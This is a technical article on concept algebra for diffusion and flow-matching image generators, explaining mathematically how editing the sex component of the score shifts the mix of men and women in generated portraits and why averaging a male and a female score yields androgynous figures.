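Projecting sex out of the original score is only half of the operation. In the example, it leaves (2, 2.08, −1.56), whose component along the sex direction is zero. A sampler that used this score would not necessarily treat men and women equally, because zero is not necessarily the midpoint between "a man" and "a woman" along that direction. The midpoint is 0.3 in the example, and it could be far from zero at another noisy image.

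The score also has to remove noise along the sex direction, as it does along every other direction. Setting that component of the score to zero amounts to predicting that the image contains no noise in that direction, so the sampler would keep any noise there as part of the picture. Under very heavy noise, the true score is close to −*y*ₜ, which pulls every component of the image back towards zero, and deleting one component of the score removes the pull in that direction.

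Zero does have a clear meaning for the centred score, which is the score minus that of a fixed baseline distribution. If the sex part of the centred score is zero, the prompt's sex part equals the baseline's. Wang and colleagues point out that adding the baseline back to both sides turns the centred version of the edit into the ordinary one. Projecting sex out of the centred score and then adding the baseline back therefore gives

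$$(I-\Pi)\,s_{\text{orig}} + \Pi\,s_{\text{baseline}},$$

so the baseline becomes the reference.

Using the empty prompt as the baseline would require no extra model evaluation, since guidance already needs its score. In the example, the sex part of that score is 0.6*u* = (0, 0.36, 0.48), and the edited score would be (2, 2.44, −1.08). Guidance would then leave the sex part unchanged, because it would be the same in both scores. However, the empty prompt also covers landscapes and objects, and it isn't clear what mix of men and women it would produce among portraits. "A person" at least describes people. With that prompt as the baseline, the portraits came out as a mixture, because the sex part of its score depends on what the noisy image already looks like.

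### Adding and subtracting whole scores

Before concept algebra, people combined prompts by adding or subtracting their scores. Concept composition adds the score of a second prompt to the first, and negative prompting subtracts the score of a prompt that describes something unwanted. Neither method confines the change to one concept. The table shows both methods applied to the example, where concept composition adds the reference score and negative prompting subtracts the score for "a man".

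| Operation | Resulting score | Position along *u* | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, −3) | −1.8 | (2, 2.08, −1.56) |
| Replace the sex part | (2, 3.28, 0.04) | 2 | (2, 2.08, −1.56) |
| Project sex out | (2, 2.08, −1.56) | 0 | (2, 2.08, −1.56) |
| Add the whole reference score | (3, 3, −2) | 0.2 | (3, 2.88, −2.16) |
| Subtract the whole score for "a man" | (1, 2, −1) | 0.4 | (1, 1.76, −1.32) |

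Adding and subtracting both change the last column, which should have stayed the same. They also shift the original sex part instead of replacing it, so the outcome still depends on how strongly the original prompt favours men. In practice, programs first subtract the empty-prompt score and multiply the difference by a weight, but that solves neither problem.

*Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023) offers a partial remedy called Perp-Neg, which subtracts only the part of the negative prompt's score that is perpendicular to the main prompt's score. This protects whatever the two prompts share, which may include maleness if the main prompt is "a king" and the negative prompt is "male".

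Wang and colleagues compared their method with negative prompting on the prompt "a portrait of a king", using the same seeds. Negative prompting with "male" left the figures male and altered other features of the pictures. Replacing the sex part of the score with that of "female" changed the figures' sex. The test is the image counterpart of king − man + woman, and it is demanding because a king is male by definition. The evidence is a few sample images, as it is for the other two-valued concepts they edited, such as dog versus cat and sunny versus rainy.

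Their only experiment with human raters tested style rather than sex. They paired seven subjects, such as a nuclear power plant and a jazz concert, with seven styles, such as Baroque painting and Gothic stained glass. They chose these 49 combinations because such pictures would be rare in the training data. For each pair, they made one image by concept algebra, one by composition and one by naming both subject and style in the prompt. Ten raters saw the three images in random order, next to one reference picture for the style and one for the content, and ranked the images by how well they matched both.

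| Raters' choice | Share of judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept algebra | 0.476 | 0.023 |
| Composition | 0.164 | 0.017 |
| Direct prompting | 0.162 | 0.017 |
| All three bad | 0.198 | 0.018 |

Concept algebra won almost three times as often as either alternative, though in less than half of all judgements. The standard errors match those calculated by treating all 490 judgements as independent, but they are probably too small because ten people judged the same pictures. Even if all ten had always agreed, leaving only 49 independent results, the lead of 0.31 over composition would still be about three standard errors.

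The projection may not account for the whole result. Concept algebra used the original prompt alone for the first 20% of the steps, which itself helps preserve the content, while the composed images came from existing software. The result supports the claim that replacing one part of a score can change a style while keeping the subject. It doesn't show how well the method changes the sex of the people in an image, which later experiments on occupations address.

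### Newer generators

Wang and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion, which predicts noise. Many newer generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, learn by a method called flow matching, as *BEM* (2026) explains. Training blends a clean image with noise along a straight line,

$$y_t = (1-t)\,y_0 + t\,\varepsilon,$$

so that *t* = 0 is the clean image and *t* = 1 is pure noise. The network predicts a velocity *v*, which is the average of ε − *y*₀ over all the pairs of image and noise that could have produced *y*ₜ. The sampler follows this velocity backwards from noise to picture.

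Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Distribution Matching*, give the formula that connects the velocity to the score. Solved for the velocity, it reads

$$v = -\frac{1}{1-t}\,y_t \;-\; \frac{t}{1-t}\,s .$$

The velocity is a multiple of the score plus a term that does not depend on the prompt. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) derives a similar formula for any schedule that blends images with Gaussian noise, so the result is not limited to straight-line schedules.

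This is all the edit needs. The term with *y*ₜ cancels when one subtracts the velocity for "a man" from the velocity for "a woman":

$$v_{\text{woman}} - v_{\text{man}} = -\frac{t}{1-t}\,\big(s_{\text{woman}} - s_{\text{man}}\big).$$

The two differences lie on the same line, so they give the same Π. Replacing the sex part of the velocity then gives

$$(I-\Pi)\,v_{\text{orig}} + \Pi\,v_{\text{ref}} = -\frac{1}{1-t}\,y_t - \frac{t}{1-t}\,s_{\text{edit}},$$

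because the two parts of *y*ₜ add up to *y*ₜ again. The right-hand side is exactly the velocity that belongs to the edited score. Guidance needs no new treatment either: Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection*, write it for velocities with the same formula as for predicted noise.

The conversion fails only at *t* = 1, where the fractions become infinite. The male and female scores are equal there, but the velocities differ by the average picture of a man and the average picture of a woman subtracted from one another. A flow-matching model can therefore supply a sex direction from the first step.

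In *Differential Vector Erasure*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use a closely related edit on FLUX.1-dev to remove unwanted content such as nudity. At each step, they compute the difference between the velocities for an "anchor" prompt and for the unwanted concept. They measure how far the velocity for the user's prompt extends along that difference, and correct it only if it points far enough towards the unwanted concept. In its simplest setting, the correction sets the unwanted part to zero. The method does not insert a part from a reference prompt.

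On 4,703 potentially unsafe prompts, the edit reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 605 to 146. Adding a fixed multiple of the difference to every velocity, whether or not it pointed towards nudity, cut the number to 22, but it also lowered a standard measure of how well images match their prompts from 30.9 to 24.8. At the same strength, a correction based on the projection, which measures the component before changing it, left 155 exposed body parts but kept the match score at 30.2.

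Zhang and colleagues argue that such projections are meaningful because flow-matching models follow smooth, fairly straight paths. The formulas above don't require the paths to be smooth or straight, since the same direction exists in the scores of older diffusion models.

The two extra runs per step raised the time per image from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps reduced this to 8.56 seconds, with 212 body parts detected. Using directions averaged in advance over two sample images added almost no time, but the count rose to 226 and image quality fell, as one would expect if each image has its own direction. Correcting only the early steps might also work for changing sex, which also forms early. But the remaining steps would use the sex component of the original prompt again, which might turn some ambiguous figures back into men.

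FLUX.1-dev is also one of the newer guidance-distilled models, which output the guided prediction in a single run. It has no explicit unconditional branch (*Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models*, 2025) and instead takes the guidance scale as an extra input (*Fast and Useful*, 2026).

A program therefore can't compute the edited prediction first and apply guidance afterwards, and it can't use the empty prompt as a baseline in the usual way. The edit would still give the right result if the network reproduced guidance perfectly. The difference between its outputs for "a woman" and "a man" would then be *w* times the unguided difference, which lies on the same line, so replacing the sex part before or after guidance would make no difference. How closely a distilled network reproduces guidance has to be tested. The relative increase in computation is also larger, because each step takes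 four runs of the network instead of one.

Some recent open models avoid the problem. The model card for *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* describes a flow-matching model trained without guidance or step distillation. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a base model for fine-tuning alongside a faster, step-distilled one.

Step distillation is a more serious obstacle. In the extreme case, a generator turns noise into a finished picture in a single run. Liu and colleagues point out that such a generator provides samples but no tractable score. One could still apply the formula to its outputs, but this would blend finished pictures of a mathematician and a person pixel by pixel, along the difference between finished pictures of a man and a woman. The network would have no further steps to turn the blend into a coherent figure.

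Other generators have no score. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image, whose weights became public in November 2026, predicts a sequence of visual tokens, each from the ones before it, and a decoder then converts the tokens into an image, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). Algorithm 1 cannot be applied to this model because it does not produce a series of noisy images. Users of commercial services that return only finished pictures cannot apply the algorithm either, whatever model the service runs, because they can change the prompt but have no access to the score.

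## Why a neutral reference prompt yields a mixture of men and women

If the sex part of the score comes from a prompt that doesn't specify sex, the edited portraits should show men for some seeds and women for others. Wang and colleagues tested this on "a portrait of a mathematician", with "a man" and "a woman" as spanning prompts and "a person" as the reference. The edited portraits, shown with the originals from the same seeds, include both men and women.

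The paper gives no counts, but a few pictures are enough to show that the edit has an effect. If the share of women were still 5%, for example, a set of eight portraits would include three or more women only about once in 170 tries. But three out of eight would be compatible with any new share between about 9% and 75%, so the expected proportion has to come from the theory.

### The score of a mixture

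The argument that keeps the sex subspace to one dimension also gives the score of a mixture: at every noise level, it is a weighted average of the male and female scores. The weight on the male score, π*ₜ*(*y*), is the probability that the noisy image *y* came from a picture of a man. With *q* the prompt's probability of a man and *pₜ* the density of the noisy images, its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{1-\pi_t(y)} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{p_t(y\mid\text{male})}{p_t(y\mid\text{female})}.$$

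The weight depends on a constant set by the prompt and on evidence from the picture, which gets stronger as the noise decreases. For "a person" with *q* at one half, the constant is zero, so the weight depends only on the picture.

A sampler that follows this score draws from the mixture in the right proportion. Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Diffusion Soup*, which combines models trained on separate collections of images. Their result requires weights that change with the noisy image, as π*ₜ*(*y*) does. Fixed weights give a different distribution, which is why the averaged nurse scores produced androgynous figures.

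The edited score for the mathematician is close to such a mixture score but not identical to it. Suppose that both prompts satisfy the conditions for splitting the score into a sex part *s_Z*, a part *s_W* for everything else the prompt controls, and a common remainder *s*₀. Substituting these parts into the edit gives

$$s_{\text{edit}} = \underbrace{s_Z[\text{person}] + s_W[\text{mathematician}] + s_0}_{\text{mathematicians with the sex ratio of "a person"}} + \;\Pi\big(s_W[\text{person}] - s_W[\text{mathematician}]\big).$$

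The last term is zero if the differences between the prompts other than sex are perpendicular to the sex direction. Otherwise it pushes every figure a little towards one sex. For example, "a portrait" implies a close view of a face and "a person" does not, and this difference in framing may well overlap with the sex direction. The edited share should therefore be close to the share for "a person", but need not match it.

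### Two humps on a line

A one-dimensional example shows when the proportion of women has an effect. Let each "image" be a single number. The numbers for men are normally distributed with mean −3 and variance 1, and those for women with mean +3 and variance 1. The proportion of women is either 0.5 or 0.1.

With signal scale α, the noisy number is α times the clean one plus noise of variance 1 − α². The humps move to ±*m*, where *m* = 3α, and their variance stays at 1. If ρ is the probability that a noisy number *x* came from the women's hump, the score is

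$$s(x) = -x + m\,(2\rho - 1), \qquad \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \log\frac{\text{share}}{1-\text{share}} + 2mx.$$

Without noise, the evidence at *x* = 3 is *e*¹⁸, or about 66 million to one in favour of a woman. With odds that large, the scores for prior shares of 0.5 and 0.1 differ by less than a millionth. At α = 0.2, the humps lie at ±0.6. The evidence at *x* = 0.6 is only about 2 to 1, and the scores are −0.39 for a prior share of 0.5 and −0.98 for 0.1. The table gives the same comparison at other noise levels, always at the centre of the women's hump.

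| Signal scale α | Centres of the humps | ρ if the share is 0.5 | ρ if the share is 0.1 | Difference between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | ±3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0000007 |
| 0.8 | ±2.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | ±1.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | ±0.9 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | ±0.6 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | ±0.3 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | ±0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

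The difference between the scores is the distance between the humps, 2*m*, times the difference between the two values of ρ. This product is near zero when there is little noise, because both values of ρ are close to 1, and when the noise is extreme, because the humps coincide. The share strongly affects the score at intermediate noise levels, where the humps overlap but remain distinct.

The example also shows what to expect from portraits paired by seed. Many samplers add no noise after the start, so the starting number determines the outcome. On a line, the paths of two such samples cannot cross, so the samples stay in the same order. With a share of 0.5, every start above 0 ends in the women's hump. With a share of 0.1, only starts above about 1.28 do, the top tenth of a normal distribution. Raising the share from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore changes the starts between 0 and 1.28 from men to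 women and leaves the rest as they were. Real images have thousands of dimensions and no such order, but the edit should likewise change mainly the seeds that were already close to producing a woman.

### How a figure settles on one sex

A figure's sex is undetermined early in sampling, and almost nothing changes it later. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, explained the transition with an idea from physics. A hot magnet has no preferred direction. As it cools, small fluctuations determine which direction it takes, although the laws that govern it are the same for both.

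Their simplest case has two possible data points, −1 and +1, with equal probability. They describe the sampler's average motion as that of a ball in a changing landscape. At first the landscape has one valley, centred on zero, and any random step away from the centre tends to reverse itself. When the signal scale reaches √(√2 − 1), or about 0.64, the bottom of the valley turns into a ridge. A valley opens on each side of the ridge, and the two valleys move towards −1 and +1. Random steps taken near this moment grow and determine where the sample ends up. Once the sample is well inside one valley, further noise hardly ever carries it back over the ridge.

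For the humps at ±3, the same calculation gives a split at α ≈ 0.24, near the noise levels where the share affects the score most. If the shares are unequal, the early valley lies on the side of the larger hump. The valley for the smaller hump opens later, and fewer samples reach it.

Trained networks show the same pattern. Raya and Ambrogioni took pairs of generated celebrity faces and traced the landscape along a curve from one face to the other. The landscape had one valley at high noise and two later in generation. They also tried starting generation from plain noise at a lower noise level than usual. As they delayed the start, image quality stayed about the same up to a threshold and then fell sharply, as expected if the earliest steps decide very little. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) adds that in the two-point case the response to small fluctuations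 becomes infinite at the transition. It conjectures that the diversity of the images depends on sampling this region properly.

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, measured when the transition happens for sex itself. They generated 200 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from the prompt "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician", partly noised each image, denoised it again, and used an image classifier to check whether the figure's sex had stayed the same. After 80 of 100 noising steps, more than 80% of the figures kept their sex, but after 84 steps only about half did. Generation runs in the opposite direction, so the figure's sex settles roughly 16 to 20% of the way through. This agrees well with the experiments in which Chakraborty and colleagues switched prompts partway.

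If the noise has erased every trace of the original sex and the prompt gives a man with probability *p*, the old and new figures will be the same sex with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of about 50% therefore implies that *p* is near one half, so the images of laboratory technicians must have been a fairly even mixture of men and women. For mathematicians, with *p* at 95%, agreement could never fall below about 90%, however much noise one added.

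Li and Chen also proved that such windows exist for mixtures of well-behaved, single-peaked distributions. The farther apart two groups of images lie, the more noise it takes to merge them, and the earlier in generation the model settles on one. In Li and Chen's pictures of cars, size and background settled before colour. Images of men and women seem to lie far apart in current generators, since Vandewiele and colleagues describe strongly marked sex characteristics in the images from their six models.

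Generating an image of a mathematician with the edit applied involves the same stages. In the noisiest steps, the sex part of the score for "a person" gives similar weight to both sexes. If the outline happens to start looking more like a woman's, the score gives more weight to women. By the time the face is recognizable, the sex parts of the scores for "a person" and "a woman" are almost the same. With another seed, the same prompt can produce an image of a man.

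### How accurately a model reproduces a proportion

In the two-hump example the scores were exact. A trained network only approximates them, and Dennehy and colleagues asked how far an error in the score can distort the proportion. Let γ* be the true share of one hump and γ some other share. Let ℓ(γ, γ*) be the squared difference between the two corresponding scores, averaged over images and noise levels, with greater weight on the noisier levels. They define a sensitivity index

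$$L(\gamma^*) = \inf_{\gamma}\frac{\ell(\gamma,\gamma^*)}{(\gamma-\gamma^*)^2}.$$

Rearranging gives a bound on the error in the share:

$$|\gamma - \gamma^*| \le \sqrt{\ell(\gamma,\gamma^*)/L(\gamma^*)}.$$

If the index were 0.4 and the score error 0.001, the share could be off by at most 5 percentage points. When the index is small, a network can have nearly perfect scores and still produce the wrong proportion.

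Theorem 4.1 gives a positive lower bound for *L* when the data are a mixture of two normal distributions with equal variance. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is encouraging for images. Another theorem covers mixtures of any two distributions, provided that the score is insensitive to the share at zero noise and sensitive to it at some intermediate noise level. If the share is estimated from imperfect readings of the score, the best possible worst-case squared error at the intermediate level is at most half of that at zero noise.

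Noise cannot add information about the share to the images, but it can make the score more sensitive to it. The score describes the slope of the density at each point, and this slope depends more strongly on the share when the humps overlap.

The index also depends on the noise schedule, the rule that fixes how much time the process spends at each noise level. If the schedule allows little time at the informative levels, *L* is small. To separate this effect from training errors, Dennehy and colleagues sampled from a ten-dimensional distribution with two normal humps, using the exact score and only 100 steps. As they changed the schedule to lower *L*, the estimated share became more biased and more variable, but the position and shape of each hump remained accurate.

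They found the same with handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on ones and eights from the MNIST collection, then trained diffusion models on the compressed digits with a target share of 40% ones. With a standard linear schedule, the share of ones among the generated digits, as counted by a classifier, was within 1% of the target in relative terms. With an altered schedule that cut the index to a tenth, the relative error rose to 31%, or about 12 percentage points, though the digits looked about as good as before.

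Images of ones and eights are much simpler than portraits, and nobody has measured the index for sex in Stable Diffusion. But the result shows that sharp, convincing pictures are not evidence that the proportion is correct. A standard check of image quality could miss an error of this size in the edited images of mathematicians too.

### What guidance does to the proportion

The theory so far describes the unguided score, but ordinary sampling exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Let *o* be the odds of a man under the prompt and *o*_∅ the odds under the empty prompt. If guidance at scale *w* sampled from the sharpened distribution it suggests, and nothing but sex affected how well an image fits the prompt, the new odds would be

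$$o_w = o\left(\frac{o}{o_\varnothing}\right)^{w-1}.$$

If the empty prompt produced men and women equally often, a guidance scale of *w* = 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, would raise a 70% share of men to more than 99.8%.

The formula also shows that the direction of the change depends on the empty prompt. Suppose a prompt gives 60% women and the empty prompt gives 63%. The prompt gives a slightly lower share of women than the empty prompt, and guidance exaggerates that difference. At *w* = 5, the share of women would drop from 60% to about 47%.

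*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* found evidence of this in newer models. It compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, each in four wordings. With FLUX.2, stronger guidance amplified the majority in 96% of the cases where men predominate in the American workforce, but in only 40% of those where women do. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 were closer, at 75% and 71%. Guidance had no effect when the share of women was about 63% in FLUX.2 and 61% in Stable Diffusion 3, which suggests that the empty prompt is biased towards women in both. Shifting the embedding of the empty prompt towards "male" lowered these shares to 50% and 52% and reduced the asymmetry.

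Real samplers follow the formula only roughly. To draw from the sharpened distribution, a sampler would need the scores of that distribution after it has been blurred by noise. Guidance instead sharpens distributions that are already blurred, and the order of these operations changes the result. Guidance also strengthens other features that fit the prompt, such as a pose or a pair of glasses, which may be more common in pictures of one sex. According to the formula, a prompt with 70% men at *w* = 1 should reach almost 99% at *w* = 5, a rise of 29 points. Over the same range, the share of women in FLUX.2 images varied by 15.9 points on average across 33 occupations, although shares that start near 0 or 100% have little room to move.

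For the edited mathematicians, the relevant odds are those of "a person", because guidance acts on the sex part after the replacement. If both "a person" and the empty prompt were evenly split, *o*/*o*_∅ would equal 1 and guidance would leave the mixture unchanged at any scale. If "a person" were evenly split but the empty prompt gave 60% women, the formula would give 93% men at *w* = 7.5. Anyone who wants to predict the result of the edit should therefore count the images for "a person" at the guidance scale they intend to use.

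### Steps and fresh noise

The number of sampling steps can also change the proportion. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept Stable Diffusion 2.1 fixed and generated "A portrait photo of a lawyer" with between 6 and 250 steps, without adding fresh noise during sampling. They used a vision-language model to judge whether each figure was a man. The share of men tended to rise with the number of steps, ranging from 94.9% to 98.7%, which means women ranged from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. The skew continued to grow after an automatic score of image quality had levelled off.

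Their explanation is that a few large steps cause numerical errors early in generation, which throw some samples off the path to the most common kind of image. Raya and Ambrogioni report the opposite for a model of celebrity faces. With only 5 steps, the faces were less racially diverse than those from a 1,000-step sampler, and more of them were white. They attribute this to the fast sampler taking steps that were too large during the critical period. Starting generation later, so that the few steps fell within that period, restored much of the diversity.

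The two experiments differ in the model, the attribute and the use of a prompt, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But together they show that fewer steps don't always make a model more skewed, or always make it less skewed. Both also show that timing matters. In an experiment with digits on coloured backgrounds, Roos and colleagues added fresh noise at different stages of sampling. Adding it at the very highest noise levels or near the end had almost no effect on how often each digit appeared on its usual colour. Adding it in between made the usual pairing more common.

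Their results with guidance fit the pattern too. In a model trained on digits with biased colours, the usual pairing of digit and colour appeared less often than in the training data at low guidance and more often at high guidance. Since the same trained network can give both outcomes, they ask which settings reveal the distribution it has learned, and suggest using very many steps. That choice hardly matters for the edit, because its users see the proportion their own sampler produces.

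### The proportion comes from the reference prompt

"A person" happens to yield a roughly even mixture of men and women in Stable Diffusion. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) counted 50 men among 100 images for "person" and 88 among 100 for "successful person". With samples of this size, the true share of men could be about 40 to 60% for the first prompt and about 80 to 94% for the second, but the ranges don't overlap. If "a successful person" replaced "a person" as the reference prompt, the theory predicts that images of mathematicians would still show mostly men after the edit, although neither phrase mentions sex.

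Adding an ethnic group to the reference prompt, perhaps to match the original prompt, may also change the proportion of men and women without the user noticing. Gandikota and colleagues counted 48% men in images generated from "a black person" and 96% in those from "a native american person".

The prompt "a person" may not give a balanced mix of men and women in another model. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, based on about 2.3 million usable images, found that the models it tested default to men even for gender-neutral categories, and that larger models were not noticeably less biased. A reference prompt is neutral for this purpose only if a count of its images shows an even split.

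Even a balanced reference prompt can bring back part of the skew, because the weight π*ₜ*(*y*) for "a person" depends on everything visible in the noisy image, including the surroundings. Suppose "a person" gives as many men as women but places men in front of blackboards full of equations ten times as often as women. If such a blackboard is visible in a portrait before the face looks male or female, the odds of a man under "a person" are 10 to 1. The reference score then gives 91% of its weight to the male score, and the edit pulls the figure towards a man.

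The blackboard can affect the figure's sex only if it starts to form before the figure's sex settles. The cars in Li and Chen's experiment suggest that backgrounds can settle very early. To test whether the blackboard makes figures more likely to be men, one could apply the edit to "a portrait of a mathematician" with and without a plain grey background. If it does, the plain background should give more women.

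## Why averaging a male and a female score yields androgynous figures

With "a person" as the reference, the noisy image itself tips the score towards one sex. Wang and colleagues also tried a replacement that never tips. They started from "a portrait of a nurse", found the sex direction with "a man" and "a woman" as before, and filled it with half of each of two scores:

$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I-\Pi)\,s[\text{a portrait of a nurse}] + \Pi\big(\tfrac12\, s[\text{a male nurse}] + \tfrac12\, s[\text{a female nurse}]\big).$$

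The sample portraits show androgynous figures. The word describes only how they look, and whether such figures represent non-binary people is a separate question.

The evidence is a single set of pictures, and Wang and colleagues did not ask raters how androgynous the nurses looked. Their two experiments used different professions and different replacements, so comparing the nurses with the mathematicians does not isolate the effect of averaging. A cleaner test would apply both replacements to the same profession with the same seeds. Still, the theory gives good reason to expect the androgynous figures they saw.

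### Fixed weights

The nurse edit fixes the weights on the male and female scores at one half each, whatever the picture already looks like.

No fixed proportion of men and women gives the averaged score. Suppose the outline in the noisy image is ten times as likely for a woman as for a man. For the male and female scores to have equal weight, the prompt would have to produce ten men for every woman. If the outline then began to look male, the same prompt would have to produce mostly women. Wang and colleagues note that the averaged vector need not correspond to any English prompt. The closest wording may be "an androgynous nurse", which specifies a third value of the concept instead of a proportion of the other two.

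We can still say which pictures the averaged score favours. Since a score is the gradient of a log-probability, averaging two scores gives

$$\tfrac12\nabla\log p_m + \tfrac12\nabla\log p_f = \nabla\log\sqrt{p_m\,p_f}\,,$$

where *p_m* and *p_f* are the densities for male and female nurses. The square root of the product is their geometric mean. An even mixture has the ordinary, arithmetic mean as its density, ½*p_m* + ½*p_f*.

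The arithmetic and geometric means rank pictures differently. Suppose a clearly male nurse has density 1 under "a male nurse" and 0.0001 under "a female nurse", and an ambiguous nurse has density 0.1 under both. The arithmetic mean is about 0.5 for the male nurse and 0.1 for the ambiguous one, so the mixture favours the male nurse five to one. The geometric mean is 0.01 for the male nurse and 0.1 for the ambiguous one, which reverses the order. A picture that fits only one prompt can still have a high density under the mixture, but a very low density under either prompt pulls the geometric mean down.

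For the two humps at −3 and +3, each with variance 1, the geometric mean is easy to work out:

$$\sqrt{p_m(x)\,p_f(x)} \;\propto\; e^{-(x+3)^2/4}\,e^{-(x-3)^2/4} \;=\; e^{-9/2}\,e^{-x^2/2}.$$

Rescaling the total probability to 1 removes the constant and leaves a single hump at 0 with variance 1. The geometric mean puts 68% of its samples between −1 and 1, compared with about 2% for the even mixture.

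Changing the weights moves this hump. With three quarters of the weight on the female score, it sits at 1.5, so every figure becomes more feminine, but the set still doesn't divide into men and women. *ScoreFusion* (2024) applies this kind of weighting to two portrait models whose sample pictures were each homogeneous in gender and ethnicity, and plots the combined distribution along a gender axis for several weights. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) sets separate targets for the two kinds of result. One is an even mix of male and female portraits, and the other is four equally common points along an axis from feminine to masculine.

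### The pull towards the middle

At *x* = 1 in the example, the male score is −4 and the female score is +2. Their plain average is −1, which pulls the sample back towards 0. But a sample at 1 is about 400 times as likely to have come from the women's hump as from the men's, so the mixture's score gives nearly all the weight to the female score. It is about +1.99, which pushes the sample towards +3.

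| Position *x* | Weight on the female score in the mixture | Mixture score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | +0.77 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | +2.22 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.998 | +1.99 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 | −3 |

The mixture's score and the averaged score are equal at 0, but a sample displaced from 0 by 0.1 moves farther away under the mixture's score and back toward 0 under the averaged score.

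The same thing happens at every noise level. With signal scale α, the humps lie at ±3α and their scores still average to −*x*, so the single valley at the start of sampling never splits in two. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, a sample that starts at 1 finishes at 1, while the mixture score would move it to about 3.5.

Guidance makes the pull stronger. Suppose the empty prompt has the score of the even mixture. At *x* = 1 and a guidance scale of 3, the guided score is 1.99 + 3(−1 − 1.99), or about −7, which is seven times the pull of the averaged score alone. If the empty prompt produced one sex more often, guidance would shift the balance point towards the other.

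A classifier could easily mistake the averaged samples for an even mixture of men and women. The samples scatter around 0, but for 71% of them the odds favor one of the two original humps over the other by more than 9 to 1. A classifier trained only on ordinary men and women would therefore label most of these in-between figures with confidence.

### What noise does to the geometric mean

The formula for the geometric mean holds at any one noise level, but a sampler passes through many. Averaging the scores at each level does not, in general, produce the geometric mean of the two distributions of final pictures. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explained this problem for products of densities. As with guidance, adding the scores multiplies densities that noise has already blurred, which gives a different result from multiplying the original densities and then blurring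 the product.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, give a simple counterexample with two normal distributions that have the same centre but variances of 1 and 3. The geometric mean of these distributions has variance 1.5, and blurring it at the noise level where α² is one half gives 1.25. Blurring the distributions first gives them variances of 1 and 2, and the geometric mean of the blurred distributions has variance 1.33. These small differences add up along the sampling path, so a sampler that averages the scores and adds no fresh noise ends with a variance of √3, about 1.73, instead of 1.5.

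The humps at ±3 do not have this problem because their variances are equal, so the averaged score is exactly right at every noise level. Pictures of male nurses and pictures of female nurses surely vary by different amounts in some respects, so the geometric mean does not describe the distribution of the edited figures exactly, though it does explain why they gather in the middle.

Biggs and colleagues state that equal, fixed weights sample the geometric mean. Their proof relies on results about samplers that converge to the distribution defined by the score, and they attach conditions to the sampling procedure. Ordinary generation takes only one step at each noise level, which leaves little time to converge. Du and colleagues instead repeat the update several times at the same noise level, with fresh noise each time. This brings the sampler closer to the intended distribution but requires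 more runs of the network.

### Averaging whole models

Biggs and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on separate collections of images, then averaged the copies' parameters using fixed weights. When fine-tuning changes a network's parameters only slightly, its output changes almost in proportion to them, so the averaged network should give roughly the average of the copies' predictions.

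One copy had learned to make monochrome sketches and another the style of Pokémon illustrations. The averaged network drew cartoon characters in line art, although no training picture combined the two styles. A mixture would have produced sketches from some seeds and coloured cartoons from others. Biggs and colleagues suspect that the geometric mean explains the hybrids, but they leave testing this for future work.

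Their experiment on memorization fits the same explanation. They split the Pokémon pictures into two halves and trained a model on each. Both models reproduced some of their training pictures, but the averaged model's outputs were farther from the originals. A picture that only one model has memorized is improbable under the other, so the geometric mean of its two probabilities is low. The mean is also low for a picture of a clearly male nurse, because that picture is improbable under the prompt "a female nurse".

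Averaging does not always make pictures look worse. Biggs and colleagues combined nine specialist models, for subjects such as animals, food and vehicles, and the result scored 0.45 on an automatic measure of human preference, compared with 0.34 for a single model trained on all of their data. But those specialists all came from one general model and could still draw one another's subjects. Razafindralambo and colleagues studied models with less in common. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and left two categories out of each network's training. The table uses FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better.

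| How the five networks generate a picture | FID |
|---|---|
| One network alone, on average | 9.65 |
| Average of all five scores at every step | 7.13 |
| One network chosen at random for each picture | 5.86 |

Choosing a network at random samples from the mixture of networks, which covers all ten categories. Razafindralambo and colleagues suggest that averaging may instead have concentrated on pictures common to all five networks. An androgynous nurse is such a picture, but this tendency would be a problem for anyone who wanted both men and women.

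### Either distribution, or both at once

The same procedure can produce either a mix of male and female pictures or in-between pictures, depending on the weights. *The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (Skreta et al., 2024) presents SuperDiff, which has an OR rule that samples from either of two distributions and an AND rule meant to produce pictures that are equally likely under both. Each rule combines the two distributions' scores with weights that add up to 1 and can change at every step.

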